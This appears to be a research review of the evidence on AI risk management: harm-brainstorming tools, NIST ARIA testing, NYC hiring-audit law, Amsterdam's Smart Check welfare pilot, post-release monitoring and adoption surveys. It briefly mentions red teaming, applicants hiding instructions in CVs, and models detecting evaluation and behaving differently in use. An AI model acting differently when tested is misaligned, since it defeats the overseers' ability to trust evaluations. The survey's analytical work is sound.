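*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that appears beside the window where someone writes instructions for a language model. It displays news of related AI failures and suggests uses of the product, people it might affect and ways it might hurt them. In a trial, 42 Google employees first spent up to 10 minutes listing harms that an email summariser could cause. They then spent up to 25 minutes on a different product with one of three randomly assigned aids: Farsight, a lighter version of it, or a document combining existing guides. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser without any help.

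People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms at the end than at the start, and users of the lighter version listed 3.0 more, while the group with the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. The two increases were 1.21 and 1.27 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. So people kept some of the benefit for at least ten minutes after the tool was gone.

It is unclear whether the harms were any better. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, scored them for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid each participant had used. The scores showed no significant change, and the paper concludes that quality stayed the same. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ratings that noisy could easily hide a real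 improvement or decline.

Recordings of the sessions give better evidence that people's thinking changed. At first, most participants started by considering faults in the model, but afterwards more of them started by considering who would use the product and for what. For example, after Farsight suggested that personnel departments might use a toxic language filter on job applicants, some participants realised that an employer could use it on people's social media accounts.

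*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that draws up a grid with the people a system affects on one side and its possible errors on the other. The tool turns each cell into a short story, such as one about an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects, and crowd workers or a language model complete the story by describing a harm. The researchers collected 4,113 answers for five uses of AI, including hiring, and judged only 7% of them to be nonsense or not harms.

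Buçinca and colleagues compared harms listed by crowd workers, 98 across the whole study, with harms listed by the language model GPT-3. In the hiring case, the workers produced an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per affected group and GPT-3 produced 10.9. Their combined lists averaged 13.6. Buçinca and colleagues treat this as a reason to combine people and models, but the combined list was also about twice as long, so asking twice as many people might have produced some of the same gain.

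Longer lists also take more work to check. Nine professionals who reviewed the lists found harms they thought they would have missed, but warned that the tool could replace thinking up harms with the demanding work of checking them. The study produced an average of 823 answers per use, which would take the supermarket's team nearly 14 hours to read at a minute each.

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied model cards, the documents developers publish with their models. Only 14% of 450,000 cards mentioned risks, and in 96% of those the text was copied from other cards. Their tool, also called RiskRAG, drafts a risk report from the cards of similar models and from records of real incidents. In a test on popular models with careful cards, it recovered about three quarters of the risks the developers had listed. Only about a fifth of its suggestions matched a listed risk,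 although some of the others were reasonable points the developers had left out.

In a first study, 50 developers wrote an email asking their manager to approve a model for assessing job applicants. 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to the original model card, and they rated its coverage of risks at 4.46 out of 5, against 3.40 for the card. In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose between two models and explained their choice, once with ordinary cards and once with RiskRAG reports. Three of the paper's authors scored the explanations. With RiskRAG, developers named significantly more risks and remedies and justified their choices better. Designers also named more risks and gave better justifications, while the improvement among media professionals could have been due to chance.

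People may also have decided more carefully with RiskRAG. Developers changed their first choice in 82% of cases with RiskRAG and 76% with ordinary cards. But the researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer, so a changed choice isn't evidence of a better decision. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either kind of report. Their confidence fell more with RiskRAG, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

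Fewer researchers have tested the forms that organisations fill in. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), teams in a classroom each completed one of three prominent impact assessment forms for an imaginary product, such as a video chatbot that conducts first interviews with job candidates. The paper concludes that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms.

### AI as an assessor

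Organisations usually assess the impacts of AI systems in teams. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested whether AI helps these teams. The researchers ran ten workshops with 54 people. Some teams discussed a chatbot companion and others a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half of the teams could ask an AI assistant for hints, help with sorting ideas or examples of past incidents.

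| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: benefits | 68 | 29 |
| Chatbot: risks | 96 | 80 |
| Chatbot: mitigations | 78 | 54 |
| Kidneys: benefits | 33 | 27 |
| Kidneys: risks | 46 | 42 |
| Kidneys: mitigations | 59 | 29 |

Govers and colleagues report that teams with AI listed 48% more ideas about the chatbot, which matches the table. They report 22% more for the kidney system, but that is the increase in benefits alone, and the three kidney rows together show an increase of 41%. The number of risks listed is a better measure of whether people foresaw more harm than the total number of ideas. Teams with AI listed 20% more risks for the chatbot and 10% more for the kidney system. Only 16 of the 79 extra ideas about the chatbot were risks.

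Outside raters found the chatbot risks that teams using AI listed slightly more plausible than those from teams without it (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and slightly more severe (3.56 against 3.30), but no more original. In the kidney case, the risks from teams using AI were more specific to the product but otherwise about as good. The researchers also noticed that people tended to raise long-term and social risks, while the AI mostly suggested faults in the model. A team that relied on the AI too early could therefore list more risks but consider fewer kinds of risk.

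These results need replication because so few teams took part. The chatbot workshops covered three brainstorming methods and the kidney workshops two, each with and without AI, so the ten workshops had only one team for each combination. A single knowledgeable team could account for much of the difference between two combinations, and having more raters score its ideas wouldn't change that.

The most worrying result is that, after the chatbot workshops, people who had used the AI were less anxious about the product than those who hadn't, and more comfortable recommending it to friends and family (2.74 against 1.97 out of 5). They had listed more risks, but also many more benefits and remedies, and nobody had put any of the remedies into practice. One participant said the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short, which is when a real team would be most tempted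 to use it.

Language models can also estimate how large a risk is. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared their estimates with those of human experts for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and always within 15%. But the models were less consistent than the experts, whose risk estimates rose steadily with the difficulty of the task. The models sometimes gave a lower figure for a harder task than for an easier one. Small errors also carried through the calculation, so the models may have underestimated the total risk. Models could provide a quick second opinion, but an organisation using them to rank its risks would have to check the order.

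Language models seem to have more difficulty with whole documents. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), a customised model drafted a risk assessment for forestry machinery. None of the 12 safety and security experts interviewed considered the document trustworthy. They worried about over-reliance, and the draft didn't keep to the definitions of the elements of a risk assessment. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), language models made mistakes even when extracting recommended safeguards from existing frameworks, sometimes inventing, merging or leaving out items. Both papers date from late 2025 and newer models may do better, which is easy to check by comparing a model's draft with a few pages that a person has worked through.

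*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, November 2026) presents a tool that matches a new product with similar cases from 2,034 recorded incidents. The researchers trained the matching on relevance scores from a language model. A language model also compared the results with those of a simpler method, and rated RiskLens better in 86% of cases. The researchers then added criteria suggested by 21 users to both the tool and the judge's instructions, and the figure rose to 91%. The users said they considered a broader range of risks, but without a control group or independent ratings of their assessments, the study can't establish whether RiskLens is useful.

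### NIST's three levels of testing

After a team lists the risks, it has to test the system, and the result can depend on the test. *Contexts Matter* (2024) examined automated searches for unfair outputs, using 36 combinations of dataset and search method. When developers hadn't tuned the settings of the model under test, the search performed worse in 58% of combinations. It performed better in 61% when the training data had biased selection, and in 64% when the data had biased labels. These shifts are modest and inconsistent, but a developer who compares fault counts before and after an update should at least keep everything else the same.

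NIST runs its own research programme on testing, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing for the same application. Model testing uses a fixed script of questions to check whether the application does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose and then answer questions about the experience.

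In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications were chatbots for three tasks: discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning journeys. Annotators read the conversations and recorded, for example, whether the chatbot had revealed forbidden information or withheld information it should have given. NIST combined their answers with the testers' own opinions into a score from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. NIST (2025) published example scores for validity and reliability.

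| Level | Travel planner | TV chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each has a different application and task. The highest score, meaning the worst result, came from red teaming for the travel planner, field testing for the TV chatbot and model testing for the meal planner. Testing at only one of these levels would have missed the worst result for two of the three applications.

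The meal planner's poor score came from eight scripted requests for hamburgers and hot dogs, including versions for someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. Ordinary users had a better experience, perhaps because few of them made such awkward requests. In field testing of the TV chatbot, by contrast, users' answers gave it a worse score (5.00) than annotators' answers did (3.58), so reading the transcripts alone would have made the chatbot look better than it seemed to its users.

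For each application, NIST's overall score is the highest of its scores at the three levels, so a good result at one level can't cancel out a bad one at another. The rule is sensible, but NIST doesn't apply it within levels. The travel planner's field score of 2.36 is the average of 3.06 from annotators and 1.67 from users. Users may have given the better score because travellers can't easily spot an invented bus route. If so, the average understates the risk that the task was meant to expose.

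The tasks may also lack construct validity, because NIST uses television spoilers to represent private or dangerous information, and meal planning to represent risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. A chatbot that withholds the ending of a series might still disclose someone's address, and one that respects a nut allergy might still treat older people worse. Nobody will know how good these substitutes are until someone tests the same applications for the actual risks. The published scores also lack margins of error, which NIST is still working on, so the gap between 2.88 and 2.36 may not reflect a real difference. When annotators considered whether a chatbot had broken a rule, they couldn't tell in about 15% of cases.

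Combining several kinds of test would suit the hiring tool. Its developer could run old CVs through it, pay someone to hide instructions in a CV, and watch recruiters use it for a week. Only watching the recruiters would show if they were looking at the score and skipping the CV. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, which should make such combinations easier to set up.

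### From listed harms to prevented harms

Almost all of these trials were short. Farsight's participants had 10 to 25 minutes per task, and the workshops on AI assistance lasted an hour and three quarters. Risk management goes on for years, and the hard part is often delaying a release because of a risk that was listed much earlier. A trial that ends when the list is complete can't show whether people would delay a release because of what is on it.

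The participants were also unusually willing. Google's employees answered an invitation, and the developers who tested RiskRAG had signed up with a website that recruits research participants. A software engineer who helped to design Farsight admitted to avoiding compliance tools unless they were mandatory. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is about practitioners with similar doubts, whom it calls "non-champions" of responsible AI (RAI). A framework has to work for them too, and it probably makes the most difference to them, since enthusiasts would think about harm anyway.

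The choice of outcome also matters. To protect an applicant, the developer has to test for the harm on its list, find it, fix it and check the fix, and any of these steps can fail. One Farsight participant said that seeing the harms would make them reconsider whether to continue with the product, but nobody followed up on what participants later built. Cowgill and colleagues' experiment is still valuable because it measured the bias in finished programs. It also found that advice that sounds helpful can leave most people with a worse product, which counting listed harms would not have detected.

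None of these studies compares organisations that use a framework with organisations that don't. A large software company could make a similar comparison between its own product teams by introducing the AI RMF to a random half of them a year before the rest. At the end of that year, outside testers who didn't know which teams had used it could run the same tests on both groups' products.

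## Audits and monitoring of systems in use

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest substitute is to measure systems that already make decisions about people. This is harder than testing a product before release, because the organisation that runs the system usually holds the data and may have reasons not to share them.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and must publish the results on its website. The law applies to employers in the city, including for remote jobs that report mainly to an office there.

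The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare selection rates across sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. The audit does not cover age or disability, so the supermarket chain's tool could reject nearly everyone over 50 and the audit could still show no disparities.

The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply. Lawmakers expected applicants to avoid employers with low ratios, which would push employers towards fairer tools. Employers therefore have to tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it, explain which qualifications and characteristics it assesses, and let them request an alternative, though they needn't grant the request unless another law requires it.

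Whether the law covers a tool depends partly on how the employer uses it. The city's rules cover machine learning software that produces a simple output, such as a score or ranking, if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer decides whether its practice fits this description. The supermarket's tool would clearly be covered, because recruiters never look at the 1,800 applicants ranked below the top 200. A rival with identical software could tell its recruiters to give equal weight to the score, experience and availability, and conclude that it is exempt, even if in practice they follow the score just as closely.

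### Missing audits and missing complaints

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students, acting as job seekers in October and November 2023, searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then checked their findings. Eighteen employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice, including 11 that had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had published an audit.

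The other 95% may not have broken the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that it is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have sent its notices by email, put its documents where the students didn't look, or kept its audit private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which is what the researchers mean by "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops and warehouses.

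Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8, the usual rule of thumb for adverse impact. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. Withholding a bad audit may be rational for a company. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a bad ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

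The published audits could be misleading. Suppose 100 employers each use one covered tool, and 60 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. Half of the 40 employers with good results publish them, but only one of the 60 with bad results does. The public sees 21 audits, 20 of them good, and might conclude that about 5% of tools are biased when the true figure is 60%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the published audits can't establish how common biased tools are.

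Publishing every audit would help, but some detail would still be missing. The city's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for small groups are unreliable. This removed 20% of the ratios in the published audits, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Employers may also pool their data with data from a vendor's other customers, so an average could hide a bad result at one company.

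Enforcement has done little to fill these gaps. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city received two complaints in two years and correctly routed only three of 12 test calls. It adds that city staff checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17.

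The law sets no minimum ratio, so a company breaks it by failing to audit, publish or notify, whether or not its tool is biased. Those 17 problems therefore aren't evidence of 17 biased tools. The two complaints are even less informative, because applicants often don't know that software ranked them.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Even with both steps, employers can still decide that they are exempt. It would be simpler to require every employer to declare whether software scores or ranks its applicants, so that failing to do so would be a violation.

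### How Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check

Outsiders have examined Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam developed to screen welfare applications, much more closely. The fullest accounts are Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the data analysis behind the investigation. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists therefore had to trust the city to some extent, and it couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier figures exactly.

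Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, caseworkers pick out suspicious welfare applications and pass them to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to pick out the applications instead of caseworkers. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a real problem in a larger share of cases.

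The precautions covered much of what NIST lists under Map and Measure, although the city worked from Dutch frameworks. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, mentions assessments of data protection and human rights, as well as training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. An employee was to check each flagged application before a full investigation, and a different employee would make the final decision on benefits. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project.

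The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so putting everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate. The city went ahead anyway. Open Research Amsterdam, a city research platform, describes the council's part as "valuable input", which does not fit the council's call to end the experiment.

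To test for bias, the city had to choose a measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
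| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, which is a defensible choice for a system whose mistakes affect innocent people.

The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating. With base rates that far apart, Chouldechova's theorem implies that the two groups cannot be equal on every measure at once. But the base rates are open to question, because the model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and the city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement. Some of the gap may therefore reflect whom caseworkers used to suspect.

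The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between a migration background and a problem application. They did not try to correct other biases.

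The city had also measured its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

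In the tests, reweighting did what the city wanted. People with a non-Western nationality had been almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged, and that gap nearly vanished. But the gap on the last measure in the first table grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and the city's chosen measure didn't capture either change. Still, the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city decided to try it on real applications.

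### The live pilot and the decision to stop

Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications in mid-2023. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and the applications it flagged were about as likely as theirs to reveal a problem. The bias also reversed, as the last row of the table shows. The journalists found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had missed this because its bias analysis didn't look at parenthood.

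The model flagged far too many people because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher cut-off score would have fixed this.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain and may be partly due to chance. The published methodology gives no margin of error for the 22% difference between women and men. In a hypothetical pilot where 800 people of each sex applied and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of women's rate to men's would run from about 0.93 to 1.62. Because that range includes 1, a pilot of this size could produce such a gap even if the model treated both sexes alike.

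The accounts also disagree about how the pilot worked. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports describes the model fully replacing the caseworkers' selection. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could no longer compare the model with its staff on the same applications.

Some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve the model. But they couldn't say for certain that it didn't discriminate, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

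The city's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. That was the city's hope before the pilot, and the entry doesn't include the pilot's results.

### Whether the safeguards failed

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, sees the pilot as a failure of the whole approach. He argues that Amsterdam used all the recommended tools and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. He thinks nobody can fairly judge what a person will do from data on past behaviour. He had also warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off. On this view, the assessments made a bad project look respectable and kept it going for 20 months after the Participation Council asked the city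 to stop.

The pilot can equally be seen as risk management working properly. The city decided in advance to judge the model on its bias and performance in real use, and withdrew it within months when it failed. NIST asks for the same in Manage 2.4. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, regrets the decision because it returned applicants to caseworkers whose selections were also biased. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

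Smart Check passed its bias test before launch, and only live use exposed the problem. A framework that ended with pre-launch testing would therefore have approved it. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says that discrimination can only really be determined after it has occurred. If she is right, organisations should start with small pilots that they can easily reverse.

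The critics are right about the decision to begin the project. The council's main objection was that the city shouldn't use such a system on welfare applicants at all, and bias testing can't resolve that objection. NIST places the first decision on whether to proceed at the end of the Map function. At that stage, Amsterdam had spent less than it eventually did, and the affected people had already objected.

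A private company like the supermarket might not have stopped such a project, because its managers would not have to defend it before an elected council, as Groot Wassink did. They would also find it harder to detect the problem, because they have no equivalent of Amsterdam's investigators, who could establish whether a flagged application contained an error.

### Monitoring after release

Most systems run for much longer than Smart Check did, with fewer people watching. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories, shown here with invented examples for the hiring tool.

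| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether scores still predict good work after applicants start using chatbots |
| Operational | Whether the service stays available on the day applications close |
| Human factors | Whether recruiters understand the scores and open the CVs |
| Security | Whether applicants hide instructions in their CVs |
| Compliance | Whether the yearly bias audit is up to date |
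| Large-scale impacts | Whether the same people are rejected by every employer in town |

Practitioners agree that monitoring is necessary, but they have few validated methods for it. They struggle to detect drift (gradual change in a system's inputs or behaviour) and to combine logs from equipment that several companies run. Developers and deployers share too little about their data, models and incidents. There is also no agreement on who should monitor, how often, or how much of the work to automate. More testing before release can't make up for these gaps, partly because some models can detect that they are being evaluated and may behave differently in use.

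The report records difficulties but doesn't test solutions, and it is mainly about generative AI. It still shows a weakness in the frameworks. An organisation can write the monitoring plan that NIST asks for in Manage 4.1 without any assurance that the plan would detect harm. The EU AI Act has a similar gap, since it requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after release but doesn't specify how to analyse it.

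### Why incident counts are not rates

Some failures become public through the news, and incident databases collect them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that one of these, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. This 55% increase doesn't by itself show that AI became 55% more dangerous, because the count also depends on how many failures become public.

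Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why a count of AI incidents can't show on its own whether AI use is becoming more harmful. The count depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely someone is to notice and report the harm. Suppose the share of harms reported stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The incident totals for those years would then mean that harm per use fell by 22% if AI use doubled, or rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%. A change in press coverage could alter either figure by changing the share of harms reported.

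The totals also depend on how a database finds its cases. Human editors review every submission to the AI Incident Database, which keeps the quality high but favours prominent cases and English-language media. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

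Incidents also vary in how much harm they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 2025 entries summarised many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose at least 5,000-fold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Neither figure is adjusted for growth in the number of people talking to chatbots.

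They propose starting instead with a precise question that names the people or things at risk, what exposes them, the harm to count and the period, then estimating the harm and the exposure separately and comparing their growth. If harm grows faster than exposure, each use is becoming more dangerous. When the evidence is too weak to estimate a figure to within a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate, which is better than treating missing data as an absence of harm.

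Laws requiring incident reports would supply better data, but few exist. Under the EU AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers of the most advanced models and only the most severe events. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents.

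None of this would capture what happens to the supermarket's applicants. News reports favour sudden and dramatic harm, so they would miss a capable shelf-stacker who never gets an interview. A better measure would be how many capable people the software turned away each year, out of all those it ranked. Amsterdam could calculate the equivalent figure for its pilot because it knew how many applications the model had scored and which flags were wrong. For hiring, even the number of people ranked isn't public. Regulators could start by requiring employers to report it.

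## Surveys and case reports of adoption

Until regulators collect figures on how organisations use frameworks, most of the evidence comes from the organisations themselves. They answer surveys, publish policies, list their AI systems in government inventories and occasionally let researchers question their staff.

### Which frameworks organisations cite

Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey have surveyed organisations about responsible AI twice. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that more than 750 leaders in 38 countries answered the first survey. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that about 500 organisations answered the second between December 2025 and January 2026. The results leave out China.

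Respondents in the second wave were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. A company that has given nobody such a job is less likely to be represented, so the results probably make organisations look better prepared than they are. Stanford HAI's notes on methods don't give the wording of the questions, so readers have to rely on the chart labels. One chart shows which rules and standards influenced organisations' decisions on responsible AI, and respondents could choose more than one.

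| Influence | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not offered | 36% |
| AI RMF | Not offered | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
| None of these | 17% | 12% |

The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 were new options in the second wave, so nobody can tell from this survey whether their influence is growing. The longer list may also explain part of the fall in "none of these", because a company guided only by the AI RMF had no way to say so in the first wave. Even if the respondents were a random sample, each percentage in the second wave would have a margin of error of about four points, so the gap between 36% and 33% is too small to rank the two.

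Being influenced by a framework is much weaker than following it. The supermarket chain's lawyer might skim the AI RMF and use the names of its four functions as policy headings, while a rival works through all 72 subcategories for every system it owns. Both could truthfully tick the AI RMF as an influence. A company can also cite ISO/IEC 42001 without ever applying for a certificate. The figure for executive orders shows how loose the question is. The Biden administration's order on AI was no longer in force after early 2025, yet almost a year later 21% of organisations named a presidential order as an influence. Some may have had a newer order in mind, and others may have kept the policies they wrote under the old one.

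Much higher figures circulate for adoption of the AI RMF among the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Such a figure isn't credible unless it comes with a survey, its sample and its question. Companies don't have to tell NIST that they use the framework, and NIST doesn't certify them, so there is no register of users to count.

Estimates of adoption also vary widely with what counts as adoption. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2024) cites an analysis of what large companies disclosed about 2022. In that analysis, 76% had made commitments on AI ethics, employed people to work on it or publicly promoted their ideas about it. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. The 2% is probably too low, because companies may do more than they publish, but unpublished logs are unlikely to close so large a gap.

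### Policies, maturity and incidents

The share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% between the two waves. The fall is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, although a different mix of companies in the second wave could account for some of it. The figure comes from a question about the effects of such policies, which included "have not implemented" as a possible answer. It does not reflect what the policies contain, and a single page of principles would have counted as a policy.

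Answers to the same question cast doubt on how much respondents knew about their policies' effects. In the second wave, 25% credited their policies with reducing the number of AI incidents, up from 17%. But only 8% of organisations in each wave reported having had any incident. Some companies may have had incidents in earlier years and none since, but it seems more likely that many respondents were giving a general impression that policies help.

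McKinsey also scored each organisation's maturity from 1 (basic practices developed) to 4 (a comprehensive programme in full operation). The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 between the two waves, so a typical organisation is still fitting its practices into everyday work. Asia-Pacific scored highest at 2.5, and North America, where the AI RMF comes from, scored 2.2. In the second wave McKinsey added a fifth dimension, covering AI agents, so the two averages may not be fully comparable. Organisations scored relatively low on that dimension, so the improvement on the other four could be larger than the rise in the average.

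McKinsey reports that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI, such as a dedicated governance team, scored 2.6 on average, against 1.8 for those with none. This comparison is partly circular, because governance is one of the five things the score measures. McKinsey also found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were more mature and more likely to profit from AI, and concluded that the spending creates value. Company size is an obvious alternative explanation, since 41% of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend that much, while most companies with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, which gives it a reason to prefer the explanation that spending creates value.

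The share of respondents who said they were actively reducing equity and fairness risks fell from 29% to 22%, while the share working on inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. This is the most worrying result on bias, but it has had less attention than the maturity score. Organisations reported more mature risk management on average, and a single score can hide a decline in work on one risk.

When asked what held them back, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, 48% a lack of money or other resources, 41% uncertainty about regulation, and 38% technical limits. Only 14% named a lack of support from executives, but many respondents make investment decisions themselves and may be less likely than others to blame leadership. More training may also help less than the survey answers would lead one to expect, because most engineers in Cowgill's experiment didn't follow the technical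 advice they received.

The survey's most negative headline finding is that organisations have lost confidence in how they handle incidents. Among those that had had an incident, the share rating their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. The published percentages fit 64 respondents in the first wave and 38 in the second, which would mean a fall from 18 respondents to 7. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 7, so chance alone could explain it. The combined share for "good" and "excellent" fell from 67% to 42%, which is harder to explain by chance. Even this might not mean that companies got worse at handling incidents, because a company that starts to investigate its failures properly will probably rate its own performance lower than one that has never investigated them.

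### US federal agencies

US federal agencies have less choice than private companies over how they manage AI risk, because the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets minimum practices for some of their AI. OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 applies these practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

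An agency has to test a high-impact AI system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and make sure people can intervene. It also has to offer those affected a way to appeal, and consult users and the public. OMB gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop using high-impact systems that didn't meet the requirements.

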